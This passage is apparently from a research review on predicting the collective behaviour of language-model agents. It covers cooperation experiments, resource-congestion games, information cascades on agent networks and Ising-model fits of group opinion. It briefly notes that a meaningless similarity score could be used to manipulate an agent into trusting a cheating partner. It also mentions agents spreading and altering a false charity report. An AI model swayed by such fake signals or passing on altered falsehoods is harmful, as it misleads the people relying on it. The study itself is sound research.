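Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. A forecaster who had tested those models only without scores would predict almost no cooperation, and would be badly wrong about most of them once a platform began publishing scores.

The score can influence models even when it is meaningless. Kundu and colleagues told models that it came from comparing moral judgements, exam answers or random coin tosses, and the source made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 largely discounted scores based on random numbers, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100 per cent. Someone could therefore use a false score to persuade an agent to trust a partner that intends to cheat. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two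 players, so these results may not extend to a large market.

### Seven agents and one scarce resource

Likeness can cause agents to collide. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) shows that the effect of making them more varied depends on how much of a resource there is. In the paper, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for *C* of them, such as a set of charging points. If more than *C* try, the resource overloads, and agents that tried lose a point while those that held back gain one. If *C* or fewer try, the scores are reversed.

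The agents run on six very small language models, with one model used twice. In each round a model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds and predicts the next number. A separate program, which knows *C*, turns the prediction into a probability *P* that there will be room. The agent's disposition *p* then determines its chance of trying:

*pP* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *P*)

An agent with *p* = 1 follows its model's prediction, and one with *p* = 0 does the opposite. At the levels with learning, agents adjust *p* in response to their results.

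| Level | Models | Learning | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in effect: each agent tries with probability *C*/7 | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When there was room for fewer than four agents, the coin-flippers of level 1 caused the least overload and the identical learners of level 2 caused the most. Identical agents that learn from the same history can all move the same way, forming a herd of up to seven. Giving them different models breaks up the herd and reduces overload, but when the resource was scarce, varied agents still overloaded it more often than independent coin-flippers did.

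When there was room for five or six, the order reversed, and levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded the resource. Coin-flippers aim to fill it exactly on average, so they exceed the limit by chance about 36 per cent of the time when *C* is 5. Demand from the level 5 agents stayed around three or four whatever the capacity, which overloads a resource with two places but fits comfortably within five. The results crossed over when capacity was about half the population, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

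The groups at level 5 explain part of this pattern. Agents with similar dispositions usually sorted themselves into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. If each group moves as a block and the blocks are independent, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of their squared sizes. That sum is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 49 for a single herd of seven and 7 for separate agents. Dividing 49 by each sum gives effective numbers of 2.6, 1 and 7. At a capacity of two, allowing groups to form reduced overload by about 12 percentage points. When capacity was ample, allowing groups made overload more common, because demand from separate agents varied less.

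Individual success was a poor guide to how well the group did. When capacity was one, the resource overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet level 5 agents that followed their model's prediction won 84 per cent of the time, mostly by staying away from the resource.

Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give the cars identical, cheap software. That advice holds only if each car randomises independently and at the right rate. Level 1 is calculated for agents that choose at random and already know the ratio of places to agents, but the identical learners performed worst. The groups also formed through rules Johnson added to the program, so it is uncertain whether deployed agents would form them unprompted.

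Larger models don't seem to avoid the problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put three or four commercial models in a similar game. Groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8 per cent, while agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 26 to 31 per cent. The comparison between sizes is only suggestive, because other settings also differed between runs.

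A related experiment shows that better models can lose their advantage when they behave alike, and that a forecaster can estimate when this will happen. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides, with the less crowded side winning. Suppose weaker agents choose side A with probability 0.6, and stronger agents notice this and choose B with probability 0.8. If *f* is the share of stronger agents, the weaker ones produce a net pull of 0.2(1 − *f*) towards A and the stronger ones a pull of 0.6*f* towards B. These pulls balance when *f* is 25 per cent. Above that share, B tends to be the more crowded side, so the stronger agents tend to lose because most of them choose it.

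Chong and colleagues estimated the probabilities from a group of weaker agents (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and a single stronger one (Gemini 3.1 Pro). They predicted that the stronger model's advantage would vanish when stronger agents made up 14 per cent of the group, and it vanished at about 13 per cent. The close match may be partly luck, since the prediction had a 95 per cent range of 7 to 25 per cent. With six stronger agents out of 11, the stronger model did worse than the weaker one. Giving each agent a private random number should have helped the stronger agents spread out, but few of their choices followed the number, and they didn't regain their advantage.

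## Predicting cascades on a network from one agent's responses

An agent on a social network usually sees only the accounts it follows, and whether it shares a post may depend on how many of them have already shared it. When each new sharer prompts others to share, a few agents can start an information cascade. Baumann and Starnini measured how one agent responds to the accounts it follows, used this to calculate how far a post would spread among 1,000 agents, and then ran the 1,000 agents to check the result.

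### A thousand agents and four posts

All the agents run on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Each agent follows its contacts on the network and they follow it. The experiment uses three kinds of network:

- a **sparse random network**, where agents have two contacts on average;
- a **denser random network**, where they have five on average and never more than 18;
- a **hub network**, built by adding agents one at a time and linking each to three existing agents, usually ones that already have many links. Most agents end up with three to five contacts, but a few have more than 100.

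A cascade starts with a seed, a randomly chosen fraction of agents that have already shared a post. In each round, the program prompts every agent with a rise in the number of contacts who have shared the post. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement, shows it the post, and gives the number of peers it follows who support the post. The agent must answer yes or no to sharing it. An agent that declines is asked again when more of its contacts share the post, but sharing is permanent. The cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

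The four posts are short political statements: "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". For almost every combination of post and network, Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades at each of 12 seed sizes. Their "tipping seed" is the seed size at which a cascade reaches half the population. On the denser random network, it was 5.9 per cent for the post that spread most easily and 20.6 per cent for the one that spread least easily. Agents with the same model and instructions therefore needed a seed three and a half times as large for one post as for the other.

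### Measuring the response to contacts

The measurement for each post is a function *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares the post when asked once, given that *m* of the *k* accounts it follows have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated this by giving the model the exact prompt from the simulation 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k* and counting the yes answers. They used 147 values of *k* between 1 and 155, which covered every number of contacts in their networks. The standard error of each estimate is at most 0.035.

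Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them, but a smaller fraction, to have shared a post before they were likely to share it themselves. Theories of contagion usually assume that people respond either to the fraction of their contacts who have acted or to the number, but neither alone explains how these agents behaved. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, an agent shared with a probability of at most 0.01, whichever the post. When 20 of 100 had shared, which is the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28 to 34 per cent of them had, or about six or seven contacts. An agent with 152 contacts did so once 8 to 12 per cent had, or between 12 and 18 contacts.

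People may not behave the same way. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype users whose fractional thresholds did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had. They also cite work on Twitter in which well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because more messages competed for their attention.

The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. The table gives the probability of sharing after a single contact has shared, and the tipping seeds calculated in the next part from the full set of measurements.

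| Post | *f*(1, 2) | *f*(1, 3) | Tipping seed, sparse random | Tipping seed, denser random | Tipping seed, hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | Above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

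The measurements took about two million queries per post. That is enough for 400 cascades on the denser random network, where a single cascade needs at most 5,000 queries because each link can prompt the agent at either end only once. Most of the queries were needed for the hubs, since an agent with *k* contacts can face *k* different situations. For networks where nobody has more than 18 contacts, measuring 171 situations is enough. At 200 queries each, that takes about 34,000 queries, roughly as many as seven cascades. The measured responses can then be reused on any network with the same range of contacts per agent, without further queries.

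### From one decision to the final size

The first step allows for repeated exposure. An agent that ends with *m* sharing contacts has had a chance to share at one contact, at two, and so on up to *m*. It has not shared only if it declined every time. Its effective response, the probability that it has shared by then, is therefore

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − [1 − *f*(1, *k*)] × [1 − *f*(2, *k*)] × … × [1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)]

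If an agent shares with probability 0.2 after one contact and, having declined, with probability 0.5 after a second, it declines both times with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so *F* is 0.6 at two contacts. The agent behaves exactly as if it had a fixed threshold, like one of Granovetter's rioters, and that threshold had been drawn at random before the cascade began. *F*(*m*, *k*) is the chance that this threshold is *m* or lower.

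The second step is an equation that James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane published in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (2007). Let *s* be the seed, as a fraction of all agents, and let *q* be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Links lead to well-connected agents more often than to others, because an agent with ten contacts is at the end of ten links. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the fraction of agents with *k* contacts and *z* is the average number of contacts, the chance that a link leads to an agent with *k* contacts is *w<sub>k</sub>* = *kp<sub>k</sub>*/*z*. Then

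*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*) Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* *A<sub>k</sub>*(*q*)

where *A<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) is the average of *F*(*m*, *k*) when each of the agent's other *k* − 1 contacts has shared with probability *q*. The right-hand side gives the chance that the agent at the end of a link has shared: either it was in the seed, or its other contacts persuaded it. The calculation leaves out the contact at the near end of the link, because the question is whether influence can arrive from the far end. Since *q* appears on both sides, one starts from *q* = 0 and recalculates until it stops changing. The final size of the cascade then follows from the same kind of average, taken over all *k* contacts and weighted by *p<sub>k</sub>*.

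An example is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares as soon as two of them have. *A*(*q*) is then the chance that at least two of the three other contacts have shared, which is 3*q*² − 2*q*³, and the equation becomes

*q* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(3*q*² − 2*q*³)

With a seed of 10 per cent, *q* rises from 0 to 0.100, 0.125, 0.139 and 0.147, and eventually settles at one sixth. The chance that at least two of four contacts have shared is then 13.2 per cent, so the final size is 10 per cent plus 13.2 per cent of the remaining 90 per cent, or about 22 per cent. With a seed of 12 per cent, *q* rises to 1 and everyone shares.

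To find the tipping point between them, subtract both sides from 1 and divide by (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). Any solution below *q* = 1 must satisfy

1/(1 − *s*) = 1 + *q* − 2*q*²

The right-hand side has a maximum of 9/8, at *q* = ¼. A solution therefore exists only if *s* is at most one ninth, or 11.1 per cent. With a seed of that size the cascade stops at about 34 per cent of the population, but with a slightly larger seed it reaches everyone.

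Simpler mean-field theories go badly wrong because they lack refinements like leaving out one contact. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014), a tutorial, tests the same rule of two contacts out of four with a seed of 5.5 per cent. The simple theory treats an agent's contacts as a fresh random draw at every moment, so it predicts that every agent eventually draws two sharers and the whole network shares. In simulations with 100,000 agents, only a very small fraction ever shared. The equation above gives a final size of about 8 per cent.

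For the language-model agents, the calculation came close to the full simulations. On the denser random network, it put the lowest and highest tipping seeds at 5.8 and 21.1 per cent, compared with 5.9 and 20.6 in the simulations. On the hub network, it gave 4.4 and 13.3 per cent, compared with 5.6 and 14.7. Baumann and Starnini attribute the gaps near tipping points to the size of the population, since the theory describes an infinitely large network and chance smooths out the jump in a group of 1,000. They don't explain why the post about the police, and to a lesser extent the one about limiting migration, spread slightly earlier in the simulations than the measured responses imply.

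Close agreement was to be expected, because the simulated agents answer the same prompts the researchers used to measure *f* and remember nothing between answers, so *f* describes them completely. The comparison confirms that the measurement and the calculation were sound, but it provides little evidence about agents that respond to more than two numbers.

### When one sharer is enough

The post about guns tips at a seed of only 1.6 per cent on the sparse random network, the network on which the other three posts spread least easily. A condition in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) explains most of the difference. It specifies when a tiny seed can set off a cascade that reaches a sizeable part of a very large network. Near a tiny seed, hardly any agent has two sharing contacts, so the cascade can grow only through agents that share after seeing one contact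 share, which Watts calls vulnerable.

Suppose a new sharer has a link to an agent with *k* contacts. That agent shares with probability *F*(1, *k*) and, if it does, exposes *k* − 1 others. The cascade keeps growing if each new sharer leads, on average, to more than one further sharer:

Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* (*k* − 1) *F*(1, *k*) > 1

On the sparse random network, 27 per cent of links lead to an agent with two contacts and another 27 per cent to an agent with three. For the gun post, agents with two contacts add 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.27 to the sum, and agents with three add 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.44. Agents with four or more contacts bring the total to 0.79. The totals for the other three posts lie between 0.03 and 0.33.

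The total for the gun post is below 1, so a vanishingly small seed dies out. A hundred new sharers lead to 79 more, those to 62, and so on. But a seed of 1.6 per cent isn't vanishingly small, and some agents will see two of their contacts share. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), a review of how failures spread among banks, describes a refinement by Gleeson and Cahalane that takes this into account. For small *q*, their equation is roughly

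*q* = *s* + *aq* + *bq*²

where *a* is Watts's sum and *b* represents the extra effect of a second sharing contact. This has no solution, and the cascade runs away, once *s* exceeds (1 − *a*)²/4*b*. With *a* = 0.79 and an invented value of 0.7 for *b*, the limit is 0.0441/2.8, or about 1.6 per cent. With *a* = 0.33 and the same *b*, it is about 16 per cent. A post can therefore miss Watts's condition by a modest margin and still need only a very small push.

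Past its tipping seed, the gun post jumps to about 73 per cent of the agents. It could not spread much further, because only about 80 per cent of agents in such a sparse network belong to its main connected part. In the full simulation with 1,000 agents, the cascade reached half the population from a seed of about 3 per cent, so here too the small population made the predicted jump less sharp.

Watts's condition also explains why adding links can either help or hinder a cascade. If every agent shares once 30 per cent of its contacts have, only agents with three contacts or fewer are vulnerable. These agents are common in a very sparse network but too poorly connected to form a chain, and as links are added they become better connected but rarer. Watts found that, under such a fixed-fraction rule, large cascades from tiny seeds occur only between these extremes and are harder to start when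 some agents have many more contacts than others. The language-model agents did not fit the second finding. All four posts had a lower tipping seed on the hub network than on the denser random network, which has a similar average number of contacts. One likely reason is that agents with many contacts shared after a smaller fraction of their contacts had, but the seeds were also larger than those Watts considered.

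### What an average over contacts gets wrong

Measuring the response separately for each number of contacts takes many measurements, and earlier forecasts for groups of language models did not do it. Studies of majority-following, for example, measured agents that all saw the same number of others. To test how much accuracy this shortcut loses on a network, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measurements over the number of contacts, *k*. Under the averaged response, an agent's probability of sharing in a single decision depends only on the fraction of its contacts that share.

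On the hub network, the averaged response greatly overestimated how readily most agents share. It gave equal weight to each of the 147 different contact counts in the network. Agents with ten or more contacts therefore received 94 per cent of the weight, although they make up only 11 per cent of the population, and the average mostly reflected how hubs respond. For the post about limiting migration, it implied that an agent becomes more likely than not to share once 20 per cent of its contacts have done so. For agents with three to five contacts, who are most of the population, the threshold is 37 to 46 per cent. The averaged response predicted that a seed of 1 per cent or less would tip the network for any of the posts, but the seeds needed were between 4 and 13 per cent.

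For the gun post on the sparse random network, the error was in the opposite direction. The average gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 0.45 probability of sharing, but the measured value was 0.82. The forecast missed the large cascade and, at some seeds, was too low by half the population.

Better weights help, but not enough. The table shows the average gap between forecasts that use the number of contacts and forecasts that don't, across all posts, all networks and seeds of up to 30 per cent.

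| How the measurements are averaged | Average error in final size |
|---|---|
| Each number of contacts counts equally | 14.0 percentage points |
| By how many agents have that number | 9.0 points |
| By how many links lead to such agents | 7.6 points |

Predictions based on a measurement from one large group were worse in almost every case. Baumann and Starnini applied the response of an agent with 155 contacts to every agent. When they treated it as a response to the fraction of contacts sharing, every network tipped at the smallest seed they tried, 0.5 per cent, because one contact in three is a large fraction. There was almost no spread when they treated it as a response to the number of contacts sharing, because an agent with three contacts can never see a dozen of them share.

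### Why network statistics can't correct the error

A forecaster might hope to keep the averaged response, which is easier to measure, and correct the result with a factor calculated from the network. The network does affect the error. When Baumann and Starnini started from a network where every agent had seven contacts, the averaged response was exactly right because the number of contacts didn't vary. As they moved links to make the numbers of contacts more unequal, while keeping the average at seven, the error grew to between 17 and 30 percentage points, depending on the post.

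The derivation of the error shows why this is not enough for a correction. Let *F*<sub>avg</sub> be the effective response based on the averaged measurements. To a first approximation, the error in the final size is a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses:

error ≈ Σ *W*(*m*, *k*) × [*F*(*m*, *k*) − *F*<sub>avg</sub>(*m*, *k*)]

*W*(*m*, *k*) = (1 − *s*)[*p<sub>k</sub>* *B*(*m*; *k*) + *χR*′ *w<sub>k</sub>* *B*(*m*; *k* − 1)]

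*B*(*m*; *n*) is the chance that exactly *m* of *n* contacts have shared. The first term in the weight is the direct effect of a different choice by agents with *k* contacts who see *m* sharers. The second is the knock-on effect, since each of those choices changes what other agents see. *R*′ is the rate at which the final size rises with *q*.

The factor *χ* measures how strongly the cascade amplifies a small change. If one extra sharing link produces *G*′ further ones on average, those produce *G*′² more, and the total is 1 + *G*′ + *G*′² + …, or 1/(1 − *G*′). A small error doubles when *G*′ is 0.5 and grows tenfold when it is 0.9. As *G*′ approaches 1, the tipping point, *χ* grows without limit, so predictions near that point need precise measurements.

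The weight is large only for the combinations of *m* and *k* that agents often meet during the cascade. If about 10 per cent of links lead to sharers, an agent with 20 contacts usually sees one, two or three of them share, so an error in *f*(2, 20) distorts the forecast, while an error in *f*(15, 20) has little effect. Responses to two posts can depend equally strongly on the number of contacts overall, but at different combinations of *m* and *k*. On the denser random network, three posts had almost the same overall dependence, yet the averaged response was wrong by 3.7 percentage points for one, 7.3 for another and 11.3 for the third. No correction factor based on the network alone could produce all three figures or predict whether the forecast was too high or too low, because that also depends on the post.

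The formula is reliable only when the two forecasts are fairly close. For every post on the denser random network, it predicted to within 10 per cent how far averaging would shift the tipping seed. It fails on the hub network, where at many seeds one forecast is that the post reaches nearly everyone and the other is that it dies out. A forecaster then has to solve the full equation with both responses. Either way, calculating the error requires the detailed measurements that the average was meant to replace.

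### Contacts who know one another

The equation assumes that an agent's contacts influence it independently, which is nearly true in a random network. In real social networks, however, many of an agent's contacts are also linked to one another. Baumann and Starnini describe this clustering as a limitation of their forecast.

Clustering may matter less than it seems. Melnik, Hackett and colleagues (2010), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering*, compared equations of the same type with simulations on real networks. The equations accurately located the tipping point of Watts's model on a university's highly clustered Facebook network but failed on the power grid of the western United States, which is not highly clustered. Across many networks, clustering was a poor guide to the error in a related calculation. A much better guide was the difference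 between the typical number of steps separating two members and the same figure for a randomly rewired version of the network. The theory worked when this difference was less than about a tenth of the average number of contacts. A forecaster who has a map of the network can check this before relying on the equation. Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson (2010), in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks*, extended the calculation to one family of clustered networks and derived a test for whether more clustering makes cascades larger or smaller.

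Some evidence suggests that clustering makes cascades larger among language-model agents. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026), 30 agents decided whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. For claims near the tipping point, an average of 67 per cent of agents came to believe the claim on a clustered network, compared with 43 per cent on a nearly random network with the same average number of contacts. Each agent saw how many of ten peers believed the claim, whatever its real number of neighbours, so the simulation relies on the fraction rule that failed in the larger experiment. Clustering might have a different effect on agents that see their true number of contacts.

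### Agents that respond to more than a count

In the sharing experiment, an agent's contacts are indistinguishable. Banerjee and Moghaddas varied the source and found a large effect. An agent running on a small Qwen model accepted a plausible temperature once three expert peers had endorsed it, but needed more than nine if the peers were unreliable. The agent's instructions had an even larger effect. An agent told to be sceptical and independent never adopted the claim, while a credulous one needed only one peer. A forecaster can account for these differences by measuring responses separately for each kind of source and each set of instructions, but every addition multiplies the number of queries.

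When agents can change their minds, predicting a cascade requires measuring how readily they give up a belief as well as how readily they adopt it. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents surrounded by believers almost never gave up the belief. They gradually increased the number of agents programmed to believe the claim permanently until every agent believed it. When they then removed the programmed agents' influence, the other agents kept the belief. A forecast for such a population therefore has to account for its history as well as its current conditions.

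Memory is harder to account for, because the formula for repeated exposure assumes that each decision is independent of the last. Under that assumption, the earlier agent that shares with probability 0.2 after one contact and 0.5 after two has a 0.6 chance of having shared after both contacts. If it remembers refusing and sticks to its first answer, the chance is only 0.2. Remembering a refusal could also make an agent more likely to share, and only measurements on agents with memories would show which happens.

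The forecast also covers a single model with one prompt, and Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the gun post would still stand out if they reworded it. The agents could only pass a post on unchanged or ignore it. In the AI Village, the false report about the charity grew because agents altered it a little each time they repeated it, and a probability of saying yes doesn't account for such changes. The agents also had nothing to gain from one another's choices. A trading agent that sees 20 of 100 others buy may try to predict what they will do next and sell before they do. Its response would then depend on what it expects the others to do, and could change as soon as their responses changed, even if the count in its prompt stayed the same.

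## Predicting group opinion with models from statistical physics

An agent in the sharing experiment could only go from not sharing to sharing, and it treated all its contacts alike. Agents that discuss a question can change their minds repeatedly and may trust some neighbours more than others. For about a century, physicists have worked on a similar problem in magnets, whose atoms also influence their neighbours and can flip back and forth.

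### The Ising model of agents

In the model that the physicist Ernst Ising published in 1925, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random. When the model is applied to agents, "up" means yes and "down" means no. Each agent has a bias, which is its leaning before it hears from anyone else, and a temperature sets how random its choices are.

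Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be +1 if agent *j* currently says yes and −1 if it says no. Let *J<sub>ij</sub>* be +1 if agent *i* regards *j* as friendly, −1 if it regards *j* as unfriendly, and 0 if the two have no contact. The total pressure on agent *i* to say yes is

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *β* Σ *J<sub>ij</sub>* *s<sub>j</sub>* + *g<sub>i</sub>*

where *β* is the strength of the neighbours' influence and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's bias. In the next round, the agent says yes with probability

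*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*h<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup>)

where *T* is the temperature.

Suppose an agent leans towards no, with a bias of −0.5, and *β* is 0.8. Two of its friendly neighbours say yes, a third says no, and an unfriendly neighbour also says no. The friendly neighbours contribute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The unfriendly one adds another 1, because disagreeing with it means saying yes. The pressure is therefore 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.1, and at a temperature of 1 the agent says yes with probability 0.75. Without neighbours, the probability would be 0.38. Raising the temperature to 4 lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.57, and lowering the temperature to 0.25 makes a yes almost certain.

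This rule is a response function, like the one measured for sharing posts, but its shape is fixed in advance. A forecaster needs only a few strengths and biases, which can be estimated from records of agents' discussions, and doesn't have to query a model about every combination of contacts. But if agents don't respond in the assumed way, more data won't correct the forecast.

The model also has a tipping point. Take a large, well-mixed population with no biases and only friendly ties. Let *K* be the pressure on an agent when all its neighbours say yes, and let *m* be the average opinion, from −1 to +1. The population can settle only where

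*m* = tanh(*Km*/2*T*)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. When *T* is above *K*/2, the only solution is an even split. Below that critical temperature, an even split is unstable and any small majority grows. With *K* = 4 and *T* = 1, for example, a 55 per cent majority rises to 60, 69, 82, 93 and 97 per cent in successive rounds and settles at about 98.

### Nearly ten thousand discussions

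In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) fitted an Ising model to 9,600 groups of 32 agents. Each group ran on one of four small language models and discussed one question. Forty of the questions were mathematics problems with two possible answers, and 20 were political statements such as "Billionaires should not exist in a just society". For the political statements, each agent played a different person based on a real survey respondent's profile. For the mathematics problems, each agent saw the worked solution to a different problem, which gave it some expertise.

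The agents first answered alone and then held eight rounds of discussion. In each round, an agent read its neighbours' latest messages in two lists, one from sources it tended to agree with and one from sources it tended to disagree with. It answered the question five times, without reasoning, and its opinion was the average of those answers. It then wrote two sentences defending the answer it had given most often. Agents kept no record of earlier rounds. The researchers tried each question on ten networks and repeated each combination four times.

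They chose questions on which the agents' first answers varied, because a group that agrees from the start has nothing to discuss. The results therefore apply to contested questions, and agents may behave more uniformly on others.

El and colleagues call a group split when neither answer has 60 per cent of the votes. Comparing the first and last rounds gives five outcomes:

- **persistent split**: the group starts and ends split;
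- **convergence**: a split group forms a majority;
- **persistent majority**: the first majority survives;
- **divergence**: a majority dissolves into a split;
- **majority switch**: the group ends with a majority for the other answer.

The share of groups that lost or reversed their first majority reached 11 to 12 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, so a forecaster who only polled the agents beforehand would get a fair number of outcomes wrong.

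### Accuracy on new questions and networks

El and colleagues fitted the model to half the questions and to eight random networks, then tested it on the other questions. They estimated each agent's bias from numerical summaries of its profile and the question. Some predictions were close to chance when friendly and unfriendly ties shared a single *β*, so they gave the two kinds of tie separate strengths.

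Because agents seldom changed their answers, always predicting no change would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore averaged accuracy over four cases: changing to yes, changing to no, staying at yes and staying at no. Always predicting no change scores 50 per cent on this measure. The table gives results for new questions on new random networks. "Average only" is a simpler mean-field model in which every agent responds to the average opinion of the whole group.

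| Language model | Questions | Next round: network model | Next round: average only | Whole run: network model | Whole run: average only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Political | 86% | 59% | 77% | 57% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | Political | 75% | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Political | 79% | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Political | 81% | 54% | 70% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics | 85% | 65% | 66% | 56% |
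| Gemma-3n-E4B | Mathematics | 81% | 73% | 68% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mathematics | 85% | 73% | 64% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 76% | 65% | 61% | 61% |

Knowing who was connected to whom improved predictions of the next round by 7 to 27 percentage points. When the model predicted a whole run from only the opening opinions, the advantage was large for GPT-4o-mini but almost disappeared for Gemma and Llama on mathematics. On plain accuracy, which counts every prediction equally, the simpler model without this information was slightly better over whole runs on mathematics for Gemma (84 against 82 per cent) and Qwen (69 against 65 per cent).

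The fitted rule carried over to new kinds of network. El and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on square grids, triangular grids and networks whose ties followed only a few patterns. It predicted the next round with 85 to 98 per cent accuracy and whole runs with 60 to 89 per cent, and it beat the simpler alternatives on all three kinds of network. They later obtained similar accuracy in a group that mixed two newer models. The advantage was much smaller when agents updated at random times, as deployed agents probably would. A version of the model adapted to this setting had a plain accuracy only one or two percentage points above that of predicting that every agent would keep its opening answer.

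The model was better at predicting how common each outcome would be. When El and colleagues drew answers at random using the model's fitted probabilities, the simulated shares of the five outcomes differed from the real shares by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics. The largest error was about 10 points. Predicting the outcome of a particular group is harder, partly because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently.

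### Conviction, correct answers and political drift

When the average opinion is near zero, the agents may have split into two firm camps, or each of them may be undecided. El and colleagues distinguish these cases by averaging the squares of the agents' opinions, a measure they call conviction. Two agents at +1 and two at −1 have a conviction of 1, whereas two at +0.2 and two at −0.2 have a conviction of 0.04.

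Conviction rose during discussion for all four models and both kinds of question. In the Ising model, a population below its critical temperature cannot stay undecided for long, which would explain this rise. To check, El and colleagues ran the fitted Ising model at 41 temperatures and took the critical temperature to be the one at which the size of the group's majority fluctuated most. On average, it was above the fitted temperature for every model and kind of question. They changed the temperature only in the fitted Ising model, so nobody knows whether making the agents' answers more random would keep a group undecided.

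Groups tended towards consensus because agents moved strongly towards the views of friendly sources and hardly moved away from those of unfriendly ones. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, agents even moved towards the views of unfriendly sources, though less than towards those of friendly ones. Suppose a friendly neighbour in the earlier example has a pull of 1 towards its own view and an unfriendly one has a pull of 0.2 towards its own. The pressure is then 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability of a yes falls from 0.75 to 0.57. A forecaster who assumed that agents move away from an unfriendly neighbour's view would get the direction of that influence wrong.

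Different LLMs may also need different equations. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) tested older theories in which an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions it hears. One version also mixes in the agent's initial opinion. DeepSeek V3 agents followed these theories closely, while Mistral Large agents fitted them worst and seemed to combine their neighbours' opinions in some other way.

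On the mathematics problems, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong, for all four models. When El and colleagues estimated separate strengths for correct and incorrect neighbours, correct friendly neighbours had the stronger pull in every model. For Qwen, the signed part of the pull was 1.03 for correct neighbours and 0.77 for incorrect ones. Correct agents may have given more convincing reasons. But agents may also have been drawn to the right answer independently of their neighbours, and the fitted biases were probably too crude to separate the two effects. A forecaster can't use this version of the statistical model on an open question, because it requires the correct answer as an input.

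Political discussions often drifted to the right. El and colleagues measured this on 12 statements, six that a left-leaning person would accept and six that a right-leaning person would. The share of groups leaning right rose from 75 to 96 per cent on Gemma, from 52 to 67 on Qwen and from 30 to 37 on GPT-4o-mini, and stayed near 53 on Llama. GPT-4o-mini's groups mostly started on the left and still moved right, so agents' opening views don't predict which way discussion will move them. Twelve statements are too few to show how general the drift is.

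Some changes in opinion were unrelated to the question's content. The share of Llama groups favouring one of the two answer labels fell from 39 to 16 per cent, even though that label marked the correct mathematics answer exactly half the time.

### When a model runs on its own output

A surrogate model is a small statistical model that a forecaster fits to agents' decisions and then runs in their place. When it predicts only the next round, it receives the agents' real current opinions. When it predicts a whole run, it receives only their opening opinions and then uses its own predictions as input, so errors in one round change its input for the next.

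Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, asks when better predictions of each step produce a better forecast for the group. An invented example shows why they may not. Suppose every agent has a 50 per cent chance of saying yes. One surrogate model predicts 60 per cent for half the agents and 40 per cent for the other half, while a second predicts 55 per cent for everyone. The second is closer for every agent, but it overestimates the group's yes vote by 5 points because its errors are all in the same direction. The first surrogate's errors cancel out, so it predicts the vote correctly. If agents also follow the majority, so that each extra point in one round adds 1.2 points in the next, the second surrogate's error grows to 11, 18 and 27 points over the next three rounds.

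Accurate steps do limit how wrong a group forecast can be. Let *O* be some feature of a run, such as the final share of yes votes, and let *R* be the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. Write *E<sub>P</sub>* for an average over real runs and *E<sub>Q</sub>* for an average over the surrogate's runs. If both start from the same opinions, standard results in probability give

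|*E<sub>P</sub>*[*O*] − *E<sub>Q</sub>*[*O*]| ≤ *R* √(*D*/2)

*D* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *E<sub>P</sub>*[*C<sub>t</sub>* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *D<sub>it</sub>*]

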